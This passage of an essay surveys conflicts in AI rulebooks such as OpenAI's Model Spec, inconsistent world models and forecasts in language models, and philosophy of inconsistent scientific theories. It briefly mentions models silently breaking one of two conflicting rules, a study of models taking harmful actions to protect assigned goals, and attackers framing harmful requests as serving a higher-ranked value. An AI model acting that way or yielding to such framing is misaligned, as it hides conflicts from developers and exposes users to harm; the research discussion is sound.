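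A sensible programmer would probably leave the line alone and mention the missing colon in one of the comments. The program would still not run, so this resolves the conflict only if "typically" allows an exception for mistakes in the user's own code. Xie and colleagues count the case as a conflict because the *Model Spec* does not specify which rule should prevail.

Three other confirmed cases are easy to state.

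- A local law may require the model to omit something and forbid it to admit the omission, but the *Model Spec* requires the model both to obey the law and to indicate legally required omissions.
- A user may want a fictional speech in defence of slavery. One rule requires the model to state clearly that slavery is wrong, and another requires it to help with creative work without imposing a point of view.
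- A developer's program may request only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule forbids comments in such output, and another requires the model to point out false premises.

The conflict over legal omissions resembles the one over risk scores, because a legislature could create the problem long after OpenAI wrote the rules.

The fifth case is less convincing. A mother whose conduct has put a child at risk asks for reassurance that she is not a bad mother. According to Xie and colleagues, one rule permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery. But the first rule does not require reassurance, so a model that declines to flatter satisfies both. The study defines rules as inconsistent only if no behaviour satisfies both, so this case does not seem to qualify.

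Xie and colleagues also tested simpler methods, which found almost no real conflicts. When they gave the model the same groups of rules but did not require a situation and an argument, it reported 221 conflicts, of which only three were real. Most of the others disappeared once the reviewers took account of an exception, an example or the authority levels. When the model was given the whole document in one prompt, it reported 16 conflicts, all of them wrongly. Many of the conflicts that people think they see in a long rulebook are probably not real either, and the same may be true of some of the contradictions that Zhang and colleagues inferred from models' behaviour.

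However, there may be more conflicts than the five confirmed. The method checks pairs of rules within a group, so it misses conflicts between rules in different groups and conflicts that arise only when three rules apply together. For example, a model can follow any two of "answer in one sentence", "give the risks a sentence of their own" and "give the benefits a sentence of their own", but not all three. The study also does not measure how often users trigger these conflicts or what models do when they occur.

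### What models do when they cannot comply

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on 444 sets of instructions, each provably impossible to satisfy in full. All 15 models made the same kinds of choice, though nobody seems to have written these priorities down. They put instructions to include something concrete ahead of instructions to avoid something abstract, prohibitions ahead of requirements, and natural prose ahead of an imposed structure.

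The regularity seen with formatting instructions may not extend to conflicts between values. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". The models gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. When the researchers forced a choice, they got a ranking, but some of it reflected the question format more than any settled priority. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that models have structured priorities, but that these depend on how researchers elicit them.

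A model can also handle a conflict openly or silently. The benchmark *ConInstruct* (2025) distinguishes answers that ignore a conflict between instructions from those that point it out and resolve it. In the code example, a user who receives a corrected program without an explanation may not notice the change.

### What a ranking can settle

Ranking rules by authority level resolves many possible conflicts in the *Model Spec*, but it does not decide between two rules at the same level. Of the 405 rules that Xie and colleagues extracted, 190 are at the root level and 108 are guidelines, and about a third of all possible pairs consist of rules at the same level. The study compared only rules of equal authority, so all five conflicts it confirmed are of this kind.

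OpenAI could give every rule its own rank, which would settle every conflict, though not always well. Suppose the rule against comments in automated output ranked above the rule about false premises. The model would then translate the sentence about Canberra without comment, which does little harm, but it would also silently translate a label giving ten times the safe dose of a drug. If the order were reversed, the model would flag the dose, but it would also interrupt automated translation over trivial errors. The better choice depends on what is at stake, so neither order works in every case.

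A consistent ranking can also be a bad one. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) used short constitutions with explicit priority clauses in its experiments. One clause puts keeping people out of harm's way above completing the user's task, and a reversed version, which is equally consistent, puts the task first even if some risk remains.

Writing down a ranking of values does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Mahajan and colleagues instructed each model to follow its own stated ranking of 16 values, then gave the model dilemmas. The models' choices rarely matched the ranking better than before, and often matched it worse. Earlier research they cite found an improvement of about 23% with three values but only 4% with six. These experiments put the ranking in the prompt, so they do not show what training on it would achieve.

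The alternative is to leave some conflicts to judgement, as human institutions often do. A good nurse doesn't need a rule for every combination of emergencies. But judgement makes behaviour harder to predict and check, as the disagreements between Zhang and colleagues' three judges show. It would be reasonable to rank the rules that are always serious to break and give examples for the rest. The *Model Spec* already does much of this, and its examples and exceptions resolved most of the 221 reported conflicts.

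### Why conflicting rules do not make everything permissible

In standard deontic logic, two conflicting obligations imply that everything is obligatory, a result called deontic explosion. People and AI models don't behave this way. A nurse who cannot follow two conflicting rules doesn't conclude that she must steal the patients' medicine, and a model that cannot both preserve and repair a program doesn't start insulting the user. Each breaks one rule and continues with the task.

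A conflict between two written rules need not affect the others, partly because people and models mostly apply rules to situations and seldom derive new rules from old ones. In mathematics, a contradiction can spread because mathematicians use each theorem to prove others. If two rules for a model conflict over comments in broken code, the conflict matters only when someone submits broken code and wants comments. The model can still follow every relevant rule when it answers a question about chemistry.

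This protection would disappear if somebody translated the rules into standard deontic logic and had a program derive the model's obligations. Once a situation triggered two conflicting rules, the program could derive any obligation, so its designers would need one of the repairs described above. Xie and colleagues kept the rules in ordinary English for a different reason, arguing that formal languages tend to lose the distinctions between "may", "should" and "must".

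Even without explosion, the choice of which rule to break may be arbitrary. Two defendants with the same record could receive different labels because their courts prefer different definitions of fairness, even if neither court miscalculated. An arbitrary choice can still be predictable, which lets others exploit it. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) warns that an attacker can present a harmful request as serving a value that the model ranks above safety. Even if ordinary users would trigger a conflict only once in a million conversations, that rarity gives little protection against someone who is trying to trigger it.

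A model that breaks one of two conflicting rules without saying so and returns a plausible answer also gives its developer no warning of the conflict, which can then remain in the next version of the rules. People can work on a conflict once it is reported. Russell's letter led Frege to look for a repair before his second volume appeared, and OpenAI has begun internal discussions of the five conflicts that Xie and colleagues reported.

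## AI world models and beliefs that conflict

People can search a written rulebook for conflicts by reading it, but a neural network stores most of what it has learned as millions or billions of numbers, not as sentences. Training adjusts these numbers until the network predicts its training data well. Ordinary training scores each prediction separately and does not check whether two predictions fit together. A network can therefore learn to handle two related situations in conflicting ways, especially if its training data rarely connects them.

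Researchers can look for conflicting beliefs in a language model by asking it about the same thing twice. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), each model wrote an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme (a near-rhyme like "worm" and "swarm"), and then judged in a separate query whether its example was correct. Every model tested sometimes contradicted itself, with scores from 0.02 to 0.64, where 0 means perfect agreement.

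### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, applied this idea to street maps. They used records of taxi rides to generate routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next turn. Each training example contained a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, but not the map. They trained one model on 2.9 million shortest routes and another on 91 million random walks.

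Both models seemed to have learned the streets. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and the shortest-routes model found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

However, a model can make legal moves even if it contains little information about the game. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, players drop discs into seven columns, and any column that is not full is a legal choice. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The researchers therefore used two stricter tests.

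- **Compression.** If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction.** If two routes end at different intersections, the model should allow the continuations that are possible from one and not from the other.

When two routes lead to the same corner, a model that fails the compression test may treat a street there as present after one route and absent after the other. The shortest-routes model scored 0.10 out of 1 on compression and 0.20 on finding the right distinctions. The random-walks model scored almost perfectly on distinctions but 0.50 on compression.

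The researchers also drew a map from the random-walks model's routes between 6,400 pairs of points. It included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

Finally, they forced detours by replacing some of each model's turns with random legal ones. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

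| Turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-routes model | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random-walks model | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Language models had similar trouble with seating puzzles for three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression because it often gave different answers about which further clues could be true when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements.

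### Looking inside the taxi model

The map reconstructed from a model's outputs can be impossible even when the model's internal map is largely accurate. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found such an internal map in the activity of the random-walks model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from this activity at least 90% of the time. They could also recover where a street led for 89.2% of the legal moves they tested. When they changed the stored position, the model usually made the turn that suited the new position, so it was using this information to choose its turns.

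The model erred mainly because it lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. When a ride has lasted a long time and is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training, the pattern for the true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The model may then make a turn that is legal only at the other intersection. The earlier comparison with random errors could not rule out these errors because they are not random.

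Beckmann and colleagues also inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, the model represented both routes as ending at the correct intersection, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test, so the test was measuring something other than a conflict about location. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the model's success rate on a hard version of the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, though many failures remained.

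The evidence therefore no longer supports the claim that the random-walks model had an incoherent map. The original conclusion is better supported for the shortest-routes model, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position for only 12.7% of intersections. But this suggests that much of the map is missing, not that there are two conflicting maps.

### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

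In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One formula depended on one of the two masses but not on distance. They recovered Newton's law every time when they applied the same procedure to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

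The five formulas contradict one another if they are taken as universal laws. But the researchers obtained them by fitting equations to the network's poor predictions, so the network need not contain any laws. A related experiment with the board game Othello suggests what it may have learned instead. Models trained on the game often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board had the same legal moves as the real one. Training them to predict the next move had done little to correct errors in the rest of the board.

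Changes in training can remove much of the problem. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, note that the orbit model divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. With continuous coordinates and noise added to the training inputs, their transformer learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian force. For the taxi data, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that models plan better when they also learn to predict their own next internal state. In the comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, this method made the streets easier to recover but raised detour success only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

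### Probabilities that guarantee a loss

Conflicts are easier to define when a model states probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.6 and not-A a probability of 0.5. If it treats these as fair prices, it will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if A happens and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if A does not. The tickets cost 1.10 together and exactly one pays, so the forecaster loses 0.10 whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster can avoid a sure loss only by obeying the laws of probability.

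With unlimited stakes, even a tiny conflict allows a loss of any size, much as one contradiction proves every statement. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore records only whether a sure loss exists. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured how serious a conflict is, because a forecaster's answers always vary a little between runs. They calculated the profit a gambler could guarantee in an automated market where each trade moves the price, which keeps the profit finite. For the pair 0.6 and 0.5, this profit is about 0.01, and they counted any conflict at least that large as a failure.

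They tested language models on ten kinds of check. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the checks that compared an event with its opposite and 56% of those that merely reworded a question. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against models' forecasts of stock returns. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase that profit tenfold. Results depend on the check, however. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two simple checks, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other.

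### Consistency and accuracy

A forecaster can be consistent but useless, since one that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewordings. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) notes that a sure loss from betting on inconsistent forecasts does not measure how far those forecasts are from the facts. If forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 conflict, at least one must differ from the true probability, but the error may be small.

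Paleka and colleagues found that models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between inconsistency and this error was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Among individual checks, it reached 0.92 for one on conditional probabilities, but it was negative for the check on opposites when the questions were drawn from news articles. Part of the correlation may arise because better models are better at both consistency and accuracy. Adjusting one model's forecasts to remove conflicts made them more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

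Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, explain why adjusting conflicting forecasts to make them consistent can fail. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The larger win implies the smaller one, so it cannot be more likely. Setting both forecasts to 0.45 removes the conflict. But if the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was right and the adjustment made it wrong.

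It is impossible to tell from the numbers alone which of several conflicting forecasts to distrust, so Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to revise related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one. Its revisions to forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reduced different kinds of inconsistency by 82% to 90% and the Brier score, a measure of forecast error, by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score fell by only 2.7%. A purely numerical adjustment removed every conflict but reduced the score by only 2.8%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from examining the evidence for the conflicting forecasts, which resembles Norton's content-driven control.

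### Valid proofs from wrong rules

If a world model consists of explicit rules, researchers can check separately whether the reasoning is valid and whether the rules are true. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a system that plays video games without being given their rules or goals. The system writes candidate rules as short programs and tests them against every move it has observed. If an observation contradicts a rule, the system must revise or withdraw that rule before it continues playing. It then translates the rules into Lean and proves what is possible under them.

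The researchers made two game levels impossible by setting the move budget one unit too low. In all six runs, the system proved in Lean that its learned rules allowed no win. But in two runs it overestimated the budget needed to win (20 instead of 19, and 47 instead of 36). In the first case, it had not discovered that a block can collect fuel by growing over it, so its proof was valid but applied to a slightly different game. After the researchers revealed only that a smaller budget would allow a win, the system found the faulty rule in both runs and proved the correct result.

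Pan and colleagues then planted errors to test their checks. The checks rejected all 12 invalid proof certificates, the data meant to establish a result. A separate audit flagged all six vacuous claims, which Lean's kernel accepts, as it did the vacuous theorems in the benchmarks. But none of the checks detected any of the 18 wrong rules. A wrong rule can be consistent with all the others, so checking the proof does not reveal it, and someone has to compare the rule with the game.

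The proof can still help locate the model's error. In another experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received a model with one wrong rule and had to find a move that the model predicted incorrectly. On one of the levels, it succeeded in 16 of 42 runs without a list of the rules that the proof used, and in 29 of 42 with the list.

### Whether these conflicts are contradictions

One objection is that a neural network's mistakes are errors of fit, not contradictions. Two routes to the same corner are different inputs, and a network that handles one of them badly fits its data imperfectly, like a straight line drawn through curved data, without asserting anything about the corner. Conflicting answers may not even reflect conflicting beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of several hundred cases,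 such as whether a patient has kidney disease. For the most capable models, a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the others well. On this view, a forecaster that gives 0.6 to A and 0.5 to not-A may have one belief in A, of 0.55, and report both probabilities 0.05 too high.

The best reply is that people and programs use the answers as statements. If an investment program takes 0.6 from one query and 0.5 from another, its assumptions about A are inconsistent, whatever happened inside the network. Rounded computer arithmetic likewise produces a contradiction only when someone treats the results as exact. The inconsistent theory is the model's answers plus the assumption that they are all correct and describe the same thing.

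This reply works well for forecasts and seating puzzles, where the model gives a probability or a verdict. It is less convincing for street maps and force laws, which researchers had to reconstruct from many outputs. Evidence from inside the network would help, but it is hard to interpret. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a score for two competing beliefs that a model encodes at once. If their strengths are a and b, each between 0 and 1, the score is

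ab(1 − |a − b|).

It equals 1 only when both beliefs have full strength. But a model might encode two beliefs strongly while comparing them, without being committed to both.

Like the historical theories, the taxi and orbit models did well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. Conflicts within what the models had learned could explain this, if the new tasks combined the conflicting parts, but so could gaps in training, and the random-walks model failed on detours largely because it failed to track its location. The forecasts are a clearer parallel, because someone who bets only on A can use the figure of 0.6 without running into the conflict. Only someone who relies on both probabilities faces the sure loss.

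## Were the reasoners entitled to trust their results?

Explaining why an inconsistent theory gave correct results does not settle whether people were justified in believing them. They may have believed them without a good reason, like someone who glances at a stopped clock at the right moment and gets the time right. Some philosophers, called reliabilists, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows this. Others hold that the believer must also have a good reason to trust the process.

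Frege did fairly well by the first standard, since his habits of proof kept him within a consistent fragment. But nobody had doubted the laws of arithmetic before he proved them. He wanted his proofs to show that logic alone justifies these laws, which a proof from contradictory axioms cannot do.

### Wittgenstein and Turing in 1939

Wittgenstein tolerated contradictions because he thought that mathematical statements work more like rules than descriptions. If 25 boxes should hold 25 apples each and someone counts 624 apples, we conclude that the person miscounted or that an apple went missing, rather than give up 25 × 25 = 625. People adopt such rules because they are useful, and finding a contradiction among them does not undo the useful work already done. As Matthíasson explains the position, people who found a contradiction in arithmetic would go on counting and weighing, and would not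 decide that their earlier counts had been worthless. Wittgenstein likewise asked "Well, so what?" about the man who says "I am lying", who is not lying if he is lying, and is lying if he is not.

Turing's example of the falling bridge concerned clerks who apply a system of calculation without examining it. He also gave an example from a real system, saying that somebody who learned to multiply in Frege's symbolism could use Russell's paradox to get a wrong answer. Wittgenstein replied, "If a contradiction may lead you into trouble, so may anything." Turing took this to mean that a little common sense would keep people safe. Wittgenstein firmly denied that he meant this. His point was that any calculation can lead to a collapse, with or without a contradiction.

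Matthíasson develops this reply by supposing that the engineers derive both F = ma, the law relating force to mass and acceleration, and its negation. Using the law does no harm, and although using its negation may bring the bridge down, the negation would be just as dangerous if it came from a consistent theory. On this account, only the falsehood does damage, and a contradiction is no worse than any other sign that a calculus does not fit the world.

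The Patriot battery's failure at Dhahran is a difficult case for this argument because it came mainly from combining two ways of converting times. The damage still came from a falsehood, the wrong time interval, but an engineer who tested each conversion separately might have judged both good enough. Rounding errors are not contradictions in arithmetic, so the case is not quite like Turing's bridge, but it does show that using two conflicting values together can be more dangerous than using either alone.

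Interpreters disagree about what Wittgenstein was trying to do. Alessio Persichetti reads him as reminding Turing that mathematical statements do not describe an external reality, so a bridge collapse shows only that the engineers chose a bad technique. Matthíasson objects that this would not have persuaded Turing. A general who hears that the enemy has 10,000 infantry and 3,000 cavalry and concludes that it has 15,000 soldiers has a false belief about a real army, whatever mathematics is about. Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, rejects the portrayal of the two men as enemies in Ray Monk's biography of Wittgenstein and argues that they were learning from each other.

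According to *Not a difference of opinion* (2024), Wittgenstein was pointing out that Turing wavered between predicting a disaster, such as a bridge falling, and making a logical observation about what the rules allow. Wittgenstein was not denying that bridges might fall. On this reading, Turing could think he had explained what is mathematically wrong with a contradictory calculus only because he wavered between the two.

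Logically, the rules of Frege's system allow a wrong multiplication, but whether anyone would carry one out depends on the person. Frege was unlikely to, because he had his own reasons for using Law V sparingly. Clerks who had only the rules would be less safe, and so would an AI prover trained to find any valid proof. Frege's care gave him some right to trust his theorems, but others would not gain that right just by having his axioms.

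### Believing only part of a theory

The philosopher Kevin Davey argued in 2014 that scientists who discover a contradiction do not go on believing the whole theory. *Holism, Inconsistency Toleration and Inconsistencies between Theory and Observation* (Martínez-Ordaz 2017) reconstructs his argument before criticising it. Davey assumes that scientists can explain something only with statements they are justified in believing. At least one statement in an inconsistent theory is false, and by explosion the theory implies every statement, so nobody who knows of the contradiction can be justified in believing all of it. Scientists therefore separate a solid part, which they believe, from a speculative part, which they do not, and they abandon the theory if they cannot separate the two.

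One of Davey's examples is the planet Mercury. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier announced that the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun was shifting by 38 arc-seconds (about 0.01 degrees) per century more than Newton's theory predicted. To explain the difference, astronomers proposed an undiscovered planet or a cloud of dust near the sun. Davey infers that they had stopped trusting their picture of Mercury's surroundings but still trusted the theory elsewhere.

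The physicists who studied radiation in a hot cavity also seem to fit Davey's account. But if they believed only the reliable part of the theory, they believed something that none of them had managed to describe. The account also applies only to contradictions that the reasoners know about, and Frege knew of none until Russell's letter arrived.

Martínez-Ordaz objects that scientists sometimes cannot tell which part of a theory is at fault, and Priest and Otávio Bueno hold similar views. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a prediction follows from a group of assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the group is wrong. Martínez-Ordaz's example is the neutrino, a particle that nuclear reactions in the sun produce in huge numbers. In the 1960s John Bahcall calculated how many should reach the earth. Ray Davis tried to detect them with 100,000 gallons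 of dry-cleaning fluid in a tank a mile underground in South Dakota. Occasionally a neutrino turns a chlorine atom in the fluid into radioactive argon, which Davis flushed out with helium and counted.

Bahcall predicted about 2.5 times as many solar neutrinos as Davis found. Bahcall had allowed a margin of 60%, but even the bottom of this range, 5.6 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, was above Davis's upper limit of 5 million. Each blamed the other's work. The comparison relied on assumptions from radiochemistry, nuclear physics, astrophysics and the theory of neutrinos, and for more than thirty years nobody could say with confidence which assumption to drop. Experiments in 2001 and 2002 then showed that neutrinos change type on their way from the sun, and Davis's tank could detect only one type.

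Davey could reply that physicists only had to stop trusting the solar model's predictions about neutrinos. Martínez-Ordaz finds this arbitrary, because the model was supposed to make those predictions. But scientists can use assumptions without believing them. Martínez-Ordaz notes that physicists often get good predictions by treating the sun and the earth as if nothing else existed, which they know is false. The neutrino case shows that scientists can keep using a set of assumptions without knowing how to divide it, which refutes the claim that they always find and isolate the faulty part. It does not show that anyone was justified in believing the whole set, so Davey's claim about belief still stands.

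### What the theory had right

Scientific realists hold that theories make successful predictions because they are at least partly true. Inconsistent theories are awkward for them, since such theories cannot be wholly true. Saatsi (2014), in *Inconsistency and scientific realism*, starts with a simple example. Light travels the length of a stick and back. The speed of light is 1 and the stick's length is 1, so the trip takes 2 units of time. Now make three assumptions that cannot all be true:

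- The stick's length never changes.
- Its length is 0.99999 while the light travels out.
- Its length is 1.00001 while the light travels back.

Ordinary calculations give 1.99998, 2 or 2.00002, depending on which assumptions one uses. In standard logic the assumptions together also imply every other answer, but each is close enough to the truth that an ordinary calculation gives nearly the right result.

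Saatsi's general explanation is that successful but inconsistent models contain unnecessary detail. In the early nineteenth century, physicists assumed that light waves vibrate along their direction of travel, as sound waves do. This conflicted with what they were learning from polarised light. But their successful calculations required only that light be some kind of wave, which was true. Saatsi explains such a success by replacing the overly specific assumption with a less specific one that follows from it and removes the conflict, then checking that the original calculation still works. Norton's treatment of cavity radiation fits this pattern.

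The expanding universe of Milne and McCrea fits less well. Removing the centre towards which all matter accelerates, which looks like unnecessary detail, does not leave a single answer, because balls and plates still give different relative accelerations. To get one answer, Milne and McCrea had to add something to the conflicting assumptions, such as the assumption that matter moves in the same way in every direction, so their success came partly from that addition.

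An explanation of this kind can also justify the scientists' own trust in their results, if they could tell which details their calculations needed. Physicists studying light waves could go through a calculation and see that it never used the direction of vibration. Those who worked on cavity radiation had no explicit list of the details their calculations needed. Saatsi presents the account as only one step in a realist's answer, which would also have to show that the true part of a model explains its success.

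Saatsi's account lets realists avoid a dilemma of Colyvan's whenever a theory's success did not depend on its inconsistent details. Some realists believe in whatever their best theories cannot do without, and at times those theories have apparently needed inconsistent things, such as infinitesimals. These realists must then either accept that belief in an inconsistent thing can be justified or give up realism. Kennedy (2022), in *Colyvan's Dilemma*, accepts the first option in a few cases, arguing that consistency is one of several virtues of a theory and that the others can outweigh it.

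### Asking how people used the assumptions

Vickers traces one dispute about classical electrodynamics to the loose use of the theory's name. In 2005 Mathias Frisch argued that the theory contradicts itself, and Gordon Belot and F. A. Muller disagreed, but they had different equations in mind. The equation physicists normally use leaves out the force that an electric charge's own field exerts on it, and leaving it out conflicts with the conservation of energy when the charge accelerates. Belot and Muller preferred an equation that includes this force, but physicists find it very hard to use. Vickers would ask instead what physicists did with the equations. *Eliminating inconsistency in science*, Newman's (2014) review of Vickers's book, lists the questions Vickers would put to any set of assumptions, including whether scientists really relied on them, what attitude they took to them, and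 how they avoided deriving everything from a contradiction.

Gustav Kirchhoff's 1882 theory of diffraction predicts the brightness of light beyond a hole in a screen. He assumed that the light in the hole is the same as it would be without the screen, and that there is no light immediately behind the solid part. From these and three other assumptions he derived a remarkably accurate formula. Ten years later, Poincaré noticed that the formula contradicts the first two assumptions. Physicists kept the formula and ignored what it implied about the light in the hole and directly behind the screen.

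Physicists who used Kirchhoff's formula never believed the assumptions behind it, which describe an infinitely thin and perfectly opaque screen. At most they believed that the assumptions were approximately true of real screens. Vickers points out that valid reasoning from approximately true premises can lead far from the truth. Suppose someone measures two rods, each to within 1 millimetre. The sum of the measurements is right to within 2 millimetres. But if the first rod is really 1 millimetre longer than the second, the measured difference could be anything from −1 to 3 millimetres, so the second rod may appear longer. People who reason from approximately true premises therefore have to check their results by other means. Agreement with experiments gave physicists good reason to trust Kirchhoff's formula, which the derivation alone would not have done.

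Brown, who devised chunk and permeate with Priest, argues in *Paraconsistency, Pluralistic Models and Reasoning in Climate Science* (2017) that Vickers leaves out the hardest question, which is how scientists drew reliable conclusions from conflicting premises, whether or not they believed those premises. A consistent theory found later does not explain this, because the scientists did not have it. But Brown notes that people can have convincing evidence that a method is reliable before anyone resolves the contradiction in it.

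The best defence of those who used the early calculus seems to be that they could compare its answers with tangents and areas the Greeks had already found by other methods. Berkeley was right that correct answers do not prove the rules sound, but a long run of them is good evidence, though only about problems like those already tried. Cauchy's theorem about continuous sums, for example, holds for power series, which mathematicians used constantly, but fails for Abel's series. Nobody could check the force on a star in an infinite universe, so Newton had much less right to trust his answer of zero than to trust his tangents.

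### The preface paradox

David Makinson described the preface paradox in 1965. In it, an author reasonably believes every claim in a carefully checked book, but also admits in the preface that some mistakes surely remain.

Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true. The chance that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The author should therefore be 99% sure of each claim and about 95% sure that at least one is false. These probabilities are consistent, so nobody could use them to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the author a loss. If believing something means being very sure of it, the author's beliefs are inconsistent but still reasonable.

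Reasoning from the claims is riskier than believing them separately. A validly drawn conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so its chance of being false is at most the sum of the premises' chances. For a conclusion drawn from three of the claims, that limit is 3%. For a conclusion drawn from 100 of them, the limit reaches 100%, and the argument provides no assurance. The author can rely on arguments that use only a few of the book's claims, but not on everything that follows from all of them together.

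The same calculation shows why the preface paradox does not excuse Frege. If several premises contradict each other, at least one is false, so their chances of being false must add up to at least 100%. If each premise is only 1% likely to be false, a contradiction needs at least 100 of them. Russell's contradiction needs only two, Law V and comprehension, so anyone who knew of it would have had to give at least one of them a probability of 50% or less. Frege's confidence in each axiom until June 1902 is excusable because he had tried to rule out a contradiction and had not found this one.

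The paradox is a better defence of people who rely on many separate sources. Brown describes how, in the late nineteenth century, geologists estimated the earth's age from erosion and sedimentation, while physicists estimated it from the rate at which a hot ball of rock would cool. The results conflicted, and both groups carried on with their own work. A person at the time could reasonably have accepted most of geology and most of physics, as long as they did not combine the two to draw conclusions about the earth's age.

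### Inconsistent theories that nobody remembers

The record of inconsistent theories may look better than it is, because philosophers tend to study the ones that worked, such as the early calculus. If a hundred inconsistent theories had appeared in the same century and ninety-five had led to nonsense, hardly anyone would have written about those ninety-five, and the other five would suggest that contradictions do little harm. Selection also affects which results survive from a successful theory. Zermelo, for example, looked for axioms that would keep the theorems mathematicians valued.

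Vickers's book does not correct for this. Its main cases are the ones philosophers most often cite as inconsistent, so they are mostly famous successes. Newman also complains that these cases, all from physics and mathematics, are too narrow a basis for conclusions about science in general.

A fairer test would start from a list of theories compiled without regard to success, such as every theory proposed in certain journals over several decades. Researchers would write down each theory's assumptions, search them for contradictions, and compare how many results survived from the inconsistent theories and from consistent ones of the same age and subject. They would have to search the failed theories as thoroughly as the successful ones, because scientists examine a successful theory for longer and are more likely to find any contradiction in it. This would take a lot of work, since it can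 be hard to establish what even one group of scientists assumed.

The audit of Lean benchmarks by Ammanamanchi and colleagues comes closer to such a test, because it covered whole collections of problems, whether or not anyone had solved them. But it examined separate problem statements and did not measure how often people reach true conclusions from contradictory assumptions. Less successful theories in logic include Church's logic of 1932, Quine's extended set theory of 1940 and Martin-Löf's type theory of 1971, which all turned out to be inconsistent within a few years. These are not a random sample either. Logicians look for contradictions in new formal systems, which may be why they found these so quickly.

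Selection bias does not undermine the explanations of particular successes. For example, the laws of arithmetic follow from Hume's Principle regardless of how many other systems failed. But selection bias matters to anyone who suspects a contradiction in their own theory and hopes its results will survive, as Frege's did. A few famous survivors are weak evidence that they will, and independent checks of the results would be much stronger evidence.
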